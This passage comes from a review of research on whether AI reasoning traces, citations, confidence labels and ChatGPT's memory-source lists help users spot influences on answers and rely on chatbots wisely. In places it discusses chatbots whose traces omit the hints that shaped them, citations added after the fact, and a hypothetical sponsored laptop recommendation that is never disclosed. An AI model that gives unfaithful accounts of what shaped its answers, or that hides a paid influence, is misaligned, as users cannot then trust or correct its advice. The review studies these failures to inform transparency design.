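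The example also suggests that 29% is too low an estimate of how often users would notice an influence. Deleting a filler phrase changed what the model wrote next, but the study didn't test whether it changed the final answer. A shopper only needs to notice a line about a sponsor, which should be much easier than predicting the effect of "Hmm". The study does cast doubt on whether people can work out from a trace how the model got from one thought to the next.

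*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing whether people both notice and correct an AI's bias. Participants saw loan applications with an AI's prediction of whether each borrower would repay on time. The researchers had deliberately trained the AI to be biased against women. One version used the applicant's gender directly, while another used the applicant's university, so that attending a women's college counted against her. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction.

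The chart helped people notice the unfairness when it listed gender, but not when it listed the university. But in both versions, people who saw the chart followed the biased predictions more often, and their decisions became less fair. An explanation can make people both more aware of a bias and more likely to follow it.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the AI was biased. In the university version, they also told some participants which universities were linked to women. People who learned of both the bias and the link became better at recognising the unfairness and predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. So did people who learned only of the bias but had the chart. Being told of the bias seems to have given this second group what they needed to interpret the university's role.

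These results may not carry over to reasoning traces. A chart lists every factor in a few lines, whereas a mention of a sponsor may appear in the middle of several pages of reasoning. Most people also know that gender shouldn't decide a loan, but they may not know how to judge an instruction about laptops.

No experiment appears to have directly tested whether people notice a bias named in a reasoning trace and make the right allowance for it. Researchers could test this with the laptop example by comparing the choices people make when the sponsor's influence is disclosed, undisclosed and absent. In the disclosed condition, the trace would include a line mentioning the instruction to favour the brand.

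## Whether visible reasoning makes people rely on AI more wisely

Readers who can't check every step of an AI's reasoning may still use it to decide how much to rely on the answer. They rely on the AI wisely if they accept its answer when it is right and override it when it is wrong or when they know something the AI doesn't. In several experiments, people who saw an AI's reasoning agreed with it more than people who saw only its answer, but the extra agreement improved their decisions only in some cases.

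### A hiring task with a fact the AI lacked

In an experiment published in November 2025, 752 people acted as hiring managers, choosing which job candidates to hire after seeing an AI's recommendation on each. They could earn up to $6 in performance bonuses. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had only a candidate's scores for education and experience and a record of past hiring decisions. Participants also knew a relevant fact that the AI lacked. One group saw just the recommendation, another saw it with a paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw it with three separate reasons.

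| Shown with the recommendation | Agreement with the AI | Accuracy gain from the private fact |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes people trust the AI too much and crowds out their own knowledge. The results suggest this, but the crowding out was only partial. People kept 89% of the benefit of their private fact when they saw brief reasoning and 82% when they saw extensive reasoning.

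Nor is more agreement harmful in itself. The experiment had two phases, and in one of them agreeing more with the AI improved people's decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, the effect follows a simple rule:

change in accuracy = extra agreement × (2q − 1)

Here q is the share of the changed decisions in which the AI was right. A changed decision corrects a mistake when the AI is right and introduces one when the AI is wrong. If reasoning adds 4 percentage points of agreement, accuracy rises by 2 points if the AI is right in 75% of the changed decisions and falls by 2 points if it is right in 25%. A private fact tends to lower q, because people who know it override the AI mostly where the AI is wrong.

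The participants read a rewritten version of Gemini's trace. The researchers had a model put it in the first person, as if someone were working out the decision in the moment. For the extensive version, they asked for three reasons that supported the decision. For the brief version, they asked for the first sufficient argument and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". The experiment therefore tested a polished, one-sided account, which is probably more persuasive than a raw trace full of hesitations.

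One of the examples shows how such an account can mislead. The AI advised against a candidate with the lowest education score and a middling experience score. Its brief reasoning was that the company had turned down someone with the same experience and much better education. But the ten past decisions in the researchers' sample prompt also included one to hire someone with that same better education and even less experience. In those decisions, the company had also hired only one of two people with identical scores. The AI mentioned neither case in its brief reasoning, which made the precedent look clearer than it was.

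### Logic problems with summaries and full traces

Fernandes and colleagues found that reasoning summaries raised trust without changing performance. They also tested full traces. Their 559 participants each worked on ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI would get only five right. One group saw the AI's answers alone, and another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer. A third group saw the full trace and then had to press a button to see the answer.

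| Measure | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. It is also precise enough to be evidence of no meaningful effect. The 90% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from about −0.3 to +0.2 problems, so the difference passes an equivalence test with a margin of half a problem, or 5 percentage points.

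People who saw full traces solved on average 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But the full-trace group also used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full traces, and it was the only group that had to press a button for the answer. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They had checked that the two models did equally well on the ten problems, but the smaller one may have been worse at answering participants' follow-up questions.

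Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should, if anything, have helped, because it gave people a chance to think before they saw the answer. That is reasonable, but the button also let people continue without seeing the answer at all. The researchers suggest a better test, which would show some people a model's full traces and others a summary of the same traces. Until someone runs that test, the harm from full traces has been found only with one combination of model, trace and button.

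People in all three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, but those who saw full traces had solved fewer than the others. Their larger overestimate therefore came from worse performance, not a higher opinion of their own work. Calibration was poor in every group, with average Brier scores worse than always giving 50% confidence would produce.

Participants also described how they had used the AI. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group mostly took its answers, while 21% and 29%, respectively, worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the AI's. These differences between the groups could be due to chance. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one participant asked the chatbot to "dumb it down". People who rated themselves as careful planners and monitors of their own thinking overestimated their scores slightly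 more than others did, so users' belief that they check the AI carefully is poor evidence that they do.

### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

If reasoning helps people rely on AI wisely, bad reasoning should make them more cautious. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 68 people, using simple factual questions such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Each participant saw six answers with reasoning, half of it flawed. The reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

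| What varied | Answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Certain sentence | 96% |
| No such sentence | 91% |
| Doubtful sentence | 84% |

A real error in the reasoning changed people's decisions by 8 percentage points. Switching the last sentence from doubtful to certain changed them by 12, even though the researchers had assigned that sentence regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. An operator could therefore make a weak argument more convincing just by rewording its last sentence.

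Sun and colleagues describe reasoning as a tool that people use to adjust their trust. In their Miami example, though, the answer is correct in both versions. The flawed version starts with the claim that Miami is in California, then says the city is on the Atlantic, and ends with the conclusion that it isn't on the West Coast. Someone who rejects the answer because of the first step has caught a real error but made the wrong decision. If the other questions worked the same way, flawed reasoning made people's decisions worse. Outside the experiment, a bad argument is more likely to come with a bad answer, so some extra caution would make sense, though the experiment can't establish how much.

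Every participant in Sun and colleagues' study saw reasoning, so the study can't support their claim that flawed reasoning lowered trust more than showing no reasoning. They found no significant difference between showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or behind a button. But with 22 or 23 people in each group and acceptance ranging from 88% to 95%, they could easily have missed a real difference.

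Many participants said they read the reasoning to judge whether the answer was reliable. One wrote, "It shows me if the answer it provided is hiding any context." Hint tests give little support to that confidence, since reasoning traces often omit the hint that changed the answer.

Flawed reasoning can also harm users after they have made a decision. In an experiment with 160 people, incorrect explanations that came with correct advice led participants to pick up faulty strategies and understand the task less well afterwards. An AI that gives a student a correct answer with a flawed explanation may therefore leave the student worse prepared for the next problem.

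### When explanations improved decisions

Cohen and colleagues first published their experiments in April 2026 as *The Persuasion Paradox*. They claimed that fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. This fitted their first experiment, in which explanations of visual puzzles raised confidence and left accuracy unchanged, much better than it fitted their experiment with LSAT questions. In August 2026 they released a revision that softened the claim and changed the title to *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*.

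The LSAT experiment had 80 participants, 20 in each condition. Each participant answered ten questions with the help of ChatGPT, which was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
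| AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Only the people who saw the explanations scored above 60%, the score they would have got by accepting every answer. They also gave the highest ratings for clarity and understanding, so in this case people's impressions matched their results.

The form of these explanations probably mattered. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about how each of the four options related to the argument, so even when ChatGPT chose the wrong option, readers could compare its comment on that option with its comment on the right one. This format is closer to the two-sided explanations in the exam experiment than to a reasoning trace that leads to a single conclusion.

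It may also be why Cohen and colleagues found a gain of 24 percentage points, while Fernandes and colleagues used similar questions and found no gain from summaries. Another reason could be that Cohen's participants had more room to improve. With only the AI's answers, they got 48.5% right, compared with 62% in the other experiment. With only 20 people per group, the size of the gain is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

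Cohen and colleagues attribute the contrast between their tasks to the format of the problem. When a visual puzzle is explained in words, the reader has to turn the words back into shapes, which leaves less effort for checking. An LSAT question is already in words, so the reader can compare the explanation directly with the text. This is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in the models, the number of options and the kind of explanation.

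In the visual experiment that compared different kinds of help, the researchers selected ten puzzles separately for each condition so that every group would see six right predictions and four wrong ones. The predictions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the group with written explanations and from a specialised puzzle-solving model for the group with probabilities. People with explanations corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but some of that gap could have come from harder puzzles or less obvious mistakes.

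### Why reasoning makes people agree

One proposed mechanism is fluency. People tend to find text that reads smoothly more believable, and may mistake ease of reading for understanding. The cleanest test would vary only how smoothly an argument reads. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) comes fairly close, with an experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. Explanations increased reliance on the AI but did not meaningfully improve accuracy or calibration. People who saw only the predictions relied more on accurate ones than on inaccurate ones. Adding explanations increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as it increased reliance on accurate ones.

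Fernandes and colleagues also favour fluency as an explanation, but their evidence is indirect. Both groups that saw reasoning found the chatbot more interesting and exciting than the answer-only group did, and people who found it more appealing overestimated their scores more. I calculate from their figures that this greater appeal accounts for about a fifth of the full traces' effect on overestimation.

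Enjoyment of the chatbot was not randomly assigned, though, so people may have enjoyed it more because they believed they were doing well. People also found the full traces as appealing as the summaries, even though some called the traces long and confusing, which is odd if ease of reading is the cause.

Another candidate is anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to the first number or answer a person sees. Researchers can measure how far people move towards an AI's estimate:

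weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone estimates 40, sees an AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50, they have given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 in an experiment on estimates from tissue images, and participants gave the AI more weight under time pressure. Averaging is the best policy when two independent estimates are equally accurate, so a weight of about half doesn't prove bias. The effect of time pressure is also ambiguous, since a hurried person's own estimate may deserve less weight.

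Anchoring on the AI's answer can't alone explain why people agree with the AI more when they also see its reasoning, because people who see only the answer can anchor on it too. The first puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues helps separate the effects of the answer and the explanation, because people saw the answer first. The answer changed what they chose, and the explanation mainly made them more confident in their choice.

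People may also treat reasoning as a sign of competence, whatever it contains. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) changed only how long a chatbot took to start replying, and showed no reasoning. Among 240 people, those who waited 2 seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds did. Participants often took the delay for deliberation, although the researchers had added it themselves.

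Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested text that looks like thinking but contains no argument. Before giving advice on a personal problem, their chatbot displayed a statement of its aims, such as relying on evidence-based strategies, for five seconds. It generated the advice the same way in every condition. People who saw statements about expertise described the chatbot as competent and trustworthy, while those who saw no thinking described it as making minimal effort. Both studies measured impressions, so they don't show that people would act on the advice more often.

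In the hiring experiment, brief reasoning increased agreement. Waiting time can't explain this, because the group without reasoning watched an "AI is thinking" animation for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear. Three reasons produced hardly more agreement than one. If people had been weighing the arguments, the two extra reasons should have made more of a difference. The result fits better with people responding to the presence of a reason, though one reason may have been enough for everyone who was open to persuasion.

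### When visible reasoning helps

Visible reasoning mainly makes readers who can't judge it accept more answers, which helps if the AI is usually right. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. The AI was right in 73% of cases, and in those cases explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, explanations made their decisions worse. If every mistake is equally serious, accuracy in the cases the AI got wrong would have to fall by about 17 points (6.3 × 73 ÷ 27) to cancel the gain.

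The puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues gives a similar threshold. With written explanations, people accepted 84.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 16.2% of its wrong ones. With probabilities, they accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. Probabilities gave the better overall result because the AI was right only 60% of the time. If the same rates held with a more accurate AI, explanations would give the better result once it was right more than about 72% of the time. At 90%, people would score about 77% with explanations and 72% with probabilities.

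Researchers often choose questions that the AI gets wrong, since they can't study over-reliance without errors. But current models answer most everyday questions correctly. When visible reasoning makes people more likely to accept those answers, it will usually help, though only slightly, because most people would have accepted them anyway.

Good average performance is less reassuring when something has influenced a particular answer. A chatbot might be right about nearly everything and still recommend the wrong laptop because a manufacturer paid for the recommendation. If visible reasoning made a shopper more willing to accept the chatbot's answers in general, it would also make them more willing to accept that one, unless the trace revealed the payment and the shopper noticed. Like the hiring managers, the shopper also knows things the chatbot doesn't, such as how heavy a bag they can carry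 to work.

Visible reasoning helps readers more when they can check it. The LSAT explanations helped people correct the AI's errors because readers could compare each comment with the question. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reviews research in which people over-relied on AI less when they had more to gain from checking its answers. Designs that encouraged deliberation also reduced over-reliance, although people liked them less.

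The AI's probabilities can also be used to determine when a person's judgement is needed. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate answers in the puzzle task would have been if the AI's answer had been used whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when the same people decided every puzzle themselves with the probabilities in view. This method requires probabilities that track accuracy. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT often gave its chosen option a very high probability whether or not it was right, so its probabilities would have been a poor guide to when a person was needed.

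Fernandes and colleagues recommend asking users for their own tentative answer while the model is still working. In their experiment, about a quarter of the people who saw reasoning already worked this way. One of them explained, "If I was not persuaded then I would stick with my answer." The experiment didn't test whether prompting the others to do the same would improve their scores.

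## Citations and lists of sources

When a chatbot puts a link after a sentence, a reader may assume that the page exists, supports the sentence, and influenced the answer. The reader can check whether the page exists and supports the sentence by opening and reading it. This doesn't show whether the page influenced the answer, because a model can give an answer it learned in training and then link to a page that supports it.

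In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful only if the page also helped to cause the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved documents.) If a model answers that Germany's capital is Berlin and cites a page that agrees, the citation is correct. It is faithful only if the model used the page, which a reader can't tell from the text because it would be the same either way.

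Users often assume that the sources an AI system cites influenced its answer. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine thought its replies gave an at least roughly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, and two of those nine gave the sources as their reason. One user interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) said that a link makes it seem "like they actually went in and did research".

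A supporting page helps readers check whether an answer is true, even if the model didn't rely on it. It is less useful for finding out what shaped the answer. A chatbot could recommend a sponsored laptop because of its instructions and then link to a real, favourable review. The review would support the recommendation, but the reader would learn nothing about the payment.

### Pages attached after the answer

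Some systems write the whole answer first and then search for pages that match it. Others retrieve pages, write an answer from them, and run a separate search for pages to cite. Wallat and colleagues point out that in both designs the citations can't reflect how the system produced the answer. In a third design, the model writes the answer and its citations together, with the retrieved pages in its context window. These citations can be faithful, but the model may still answer from memory and cite whichever page has similar wording, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization.

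Experiments on one model's internal components suggest that citing is partly separate from answering. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) reports that strengthening certain components restored more than 90% of missing citations and weakening others removed 9 of 13 wrong ones, while the correctness of the answers barely changed. Layout also affects citation. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), turning a page's prose into a bulleted list without changing any words raised the citation credit it received by an estimated 6.7 percentage points across 113 cases.

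### Removing a source

The direct test for influence is to remove a source, generate the answer again and see what changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, score each source this way:

influence = 0.8 × change in wording + 0.2 × change in citations

Each change is the share of items that appear in only one of the two versions. If the two answers contain 20 different words between them and share 15, the wording has changed by 0.25. If the original cites pages A and B and the new answer cites A and C, they share one page out of three, so the citations have changed by 0.67. The influence score is then 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.33.

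In the worked example, one cited source had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. This result is less damning than it sounds because the threshold for "influential" is normally the median score, so about half of the ten retrieved documents will pass it however small their effects. Since the model could cite at most two, some uncited documents would almost always count as influential. The score also counts harmless rewording as a change. Faizan and Alharthi turned the removal test off for their full run of 7,405 questions because it needs about 11 answers per question, so they have no estimate of how often citations fail to match influence.

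Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran removal tests on a larger scale, with a model that predicts events from news articles. In 23% of the cases where removing an article strongly affected the forecast, the reasoning trace did not change to match, so the text showed no sign of the influence, as in the hint tests. This result concerns traces, not citations. When the researchers inserted fabricated evidence, the trace failed to reflect its influence only 2.9% of the time.

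Removing a source to see whether the answer changes can also miss an influence. If two reviews praise a laptop's battery, removing either one may not change the answer, even though the model relied on both. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) describes the reverse test, which keeps only the cited evidence and checks whether the system still answers correctly. If it does, the cited evidence may have been enough, but a model that could answer correctly without that evidence would also pass.

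### Planting words in the wrong page

To test citations, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, answer real search questions with citations. They then copied a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if that document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

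The 57% is a poor estimate of how often citations are unfaithful in general. A relevant document may have partly supported the statement before it was altered, and the experiment didn't measure how often the model would have cited the document without the alteration. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added that comparison. The planted words led the model to cite the document in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia pages, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia rate as roughly one in seven, but the three sets together give 13%, which is closer to one in eight.

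They also show that the test can mislead without a comparison. When they planted words in a document that the answer already cited elsewhere, the new answer cited that document 79% to 90% of the time. With nothing planted, the figure was 100%, because they had chosen those documents for being cited. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, planting had an effect in 11% to 20% of cases.

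Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared, which raises the rate. In Khan and Bhuyan's data, the copied words reappeared in at least 60% of answers even when nothing was planted, so the same filter would raise their 14% to at most about 23%. Most of the gap between the two studies must therefore have other causes, such as the different models or the choice of phrases.

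In one of Khan and Bhuyan's cases, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still available.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another interpretation, since they had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the cartoon page did contain the claim's wording after the planting. The test also doesn't establish where the answer came from, because the model may have learned it from the Ledger article both times. But if copying four words can change which page the model cites, a reader can't safely infer from the citation which page influenced the answer.

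More training to answer correctly doesn't seem to make models cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model with rewards for right answers. None cited more faithfully, and the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected an improvement of 7 percentage points. However, they gave every model the same five passages, so the agents might behave differently when they run their own searches.

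### Links that few people open

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, a 2025 paper by Ding, Facciani and colleagues, tested how citations affect trust. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions on any subject and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. The citations were bracketed numbers, and hovering over a number showed the web address. Some people got links relevant to the answer, and others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

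Citations raised trust, and five citations had no detectable advantage over one. Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the links were random, though less than it did with relevant links. The increase seems to have disappeared once people checked a random link. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

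Of the 1,976 answers with links, people checked the links in only 193. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the links were relevant, so any extra trust must have come from the bracketed numbers or from what people had found when checking earlier answers. The main comparison of zero, one and five citations is less certain than its p-value suggests, because it treats about 3,000 ratings as independent when each person gave around ten.

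Even the relevant links had no influence on the answers, because the researchers' system sent ChatGPT's finished answer to Google and attached the top results. Participants had no way to tell that the links were added afterwards.

### Sources compared with explanations

Kim and colleagues measured whether sources improve people's decisions. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. Participants saw the answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

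| Shown with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. Sources alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is what a good disclosure should do. But if these acceptance rates held at other levels of AI accuracy, adding an explanation to the sources would improve people's scores once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would score about 74% with both and 69% with sources alone.

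ChatGPT wrote the answers, and the researchers took the links from Perplexity, so the links had not shaped the answers. They still helped because they were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which let people check the facts. The benefit is therefore evidence for providing sources that support or contradict an answer, not for disclosing what influenced it.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Even after opening a relevant source, people usually kept the wrong answer. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong unaided, which made the AI's errors unusually believable.

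People also agreed with the AI's wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it didn't (83%). One explanation claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had such contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for part of the gap.

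### Does checking lower trust?

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose links they had checked. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people check answers they already doubt. But checking may also have given people good reason to lower their ratings, since anyone who hovered over a random link would have seen an irrelevant address. Because people chose when to check, the correlation fits both explanations.

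Kim and colleagues' results help to separate the effect of reading a source from that of already doubting the answer. People opened links about as often when the AI was right (27%) as when it was wrong (25%), so they don't seem to have been more suspicious of the wrong answers beforehand. They also rated how well each reply justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. People who had opened a link gave lower ratings than those who hadn't, by 0.25 points when the AI was right and 0.79 points when it was wrong. If earlier doubt fully explained the lower ratings, the two gaps should be similar. The extra half a point probably came from what people read, while the smaller gap for right answers could reflect doubt they already had.

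A better test would randomly assign some people to check. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar included such a group. Each of 477 people asked a supposed AI health assistant a question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

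Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could press a button to verify the answer, some had to press it, and some had no way to verify. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those with a choice verified the answer, a much higher rate than in the experiments with links. The group that had to press the button is the most informative, because doubt can't explain why they pressed it, but McVerry doesn't give that group's result separately. The chatbot's information was also always false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful.

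### Source icons and confidence labels

People report more checking in surveys than researchers observe in experiments. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American AI users, about 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. But 61% of the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link, and 58% of those who saw citations in Ding and colleagues' experiment never checked one. People probably check more when the question matters to them than when a researcher is paying them to answer it, but they may also overstate how careful they are.

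Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with source icons, a confidence label or percentage, a combination of these, or none of them. People rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated it again.

Before learning which answers were correct, people could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones, rating their accuracy at 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, respectively. High-confidence labels raised the rating by about as much as being correct did (3.77, against 3.62 for low-confidence labels), although the researchers had assigned the labels regardless of whether the answer was right. The type of indicator accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, and it had no detectable effect on people's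 trust or overall impression after they learned which answers were correct.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people ultimately judge these systems by their accuracy. That is true once people know how accurate an answer was, but by then they don't need a label to help them guess. Chatbot users are rarely told whether an answer is right, so the small effects measured before participants knew are more relevant to them. Because the study used screenshots, participants also couldn't open the sources, and the researchers didn't measure reliance. The results are therefore about how people perceive source icons, not how useful the sources are.

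Another problem with confidence labels is that people disagree about what they mean. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### ChatGPT's memory sources

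Links to web pages can't show how a chatbot's stored information about a user has shaped its answer. ChatGPT partly addresses this with memory sources, a list shown under personalised replies. According to OpenAI, the list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and emails from a connected account. Depending on the item, users can open it, correct or delete it, or mark it as irrelevant. If a company had planted a claim in the assistant's memory that the company was a trusted source, the user might find that claim in the list.

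Removing an influence can take several steps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and telling ChatGPT not to mention something leaves the original chat or file in place.

OpenAI warns that its list of sources may be incomplete, and VentureBeat reports that the company has promised to make it more comprehensive. The difficulty may come partly from how ChatGPT's memory works. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that combines information from many conversations into an updated picture of the user. If ChatGPT has inferred from dozens of chats that someone prefers expensive brands, there may be no single chat to list. Users can also read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI cautions that the summary leaves out some details.

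Memory can influence which web pages ChatGPT finds. OpenAI gives the example of using a remembered location or diet to refine a restaurant search. Every restaurant page listed might be real and support the recommendation, but the user would also need to know that memory changed the search to understand why those restaurants came up.

VentureBeat sees a risk that ChatGPT's list will conflict with companies' own records of what the system retrieved. Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the security company HiddenLayer, told VentureBeat that the feature was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own".

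OpenAI's help page gives no figure for how complete the list is. Researchers could measure its completeness by deleting one memory at a time, repeating the same question, and checking whether the list had included each memory whose deletion changed the answer. Users can try a rough version, because ChatGPT's temporary chats have a setting that ignores memories and custom instructions. A shopper could ask for a laptop recommendation several times with the setting on and several times with it off. If the recommendations consistently differed, something in the shopper's stored information or settings would probably be the cause, though the comparison wouldn't show which item.

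## Whether knowing about a bias removes its effect

A shopper who discovers that a stored memory has biased a chatbot's recommendation still has to decide how far to discount the recommendation. In their 1994 work on mental contamination, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what people need to make such a correction. *Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) defines mental contamination as unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing that leads to unwanted judgements, emotions or behaviour. It gives the example of a law-firm partner who takes a dislike to a young Black applicant, argues against hiring him, and wonders whether his race influenced her. She can't observe how she formed the impression, so she can't easily tell whether to correct it, or by how much.

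### What a correction requires

*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) summarises Wilson and Brekke's conditions for correcting a bias. A person must be aware of the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and adjust their response to match. Awareness belongs to the third step in the chain from influence to corrected judgement, and the other conditions belong to the fourth.

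Suppose a house is worth $200,000, and a biased adviser leads a buyer to value it at $230,000. The buyer then learns of the bias and lowers the estimate.

| Buyer takes off | Final valuation | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $230,000 | $30,000 too high | No correction |
| $10,000 | $220,000 | $20,000 too high | Under-correction |
| $30,000 | $200,000 | None | Accurate correction |
| $50,000 | $180,000 | $20,000 too low | Over-correction |
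| $70,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 too low | Over-correction, worse than none |

The remaining error is the bias minus the correction, so a correction in the right direction helps as long as it is less than twice the size of the bias. A buyer who corrects in the wrong direction will always do worse than one who makes no correction.

To correct for an adviser's exaggeration, a buyer needs to subtract its effect on their own estimate, which may be smaller than the exaggeration itself. If the adviser overstates the price by $30,000 and the buyer averages that advice with their own unbiased guess, the buyer's estimate will be only $15,000 too high. Subtracting the full $30,000 would make it $15,000 too low.

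Knowing about a bias doesn't reliably remove its effect. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias*, Wilson and Brekke review experiments that drew people's attention to a biasing influence. Awareness removed the effect in some experiments, but in others people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

*Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast* reports a case of over-correction. The experimenters got 83 students thinking about certain character traits, then asked them to judge a person whose behaviour had good and bad sides. Students judged the person in line with those traits unless the experimenters reminded them of the earlier task, in which case their judgements went the opposite way. Other researchers have failed to replicate many experiments of this type, so this one is weak evidence by itself.

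### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Doctors, stock analysts and researchers often have to disclose who pays them, on the theory that listeners will then treat their advice with more caution. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this theory with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Cain's doctoral dissertation gives the full design and results.

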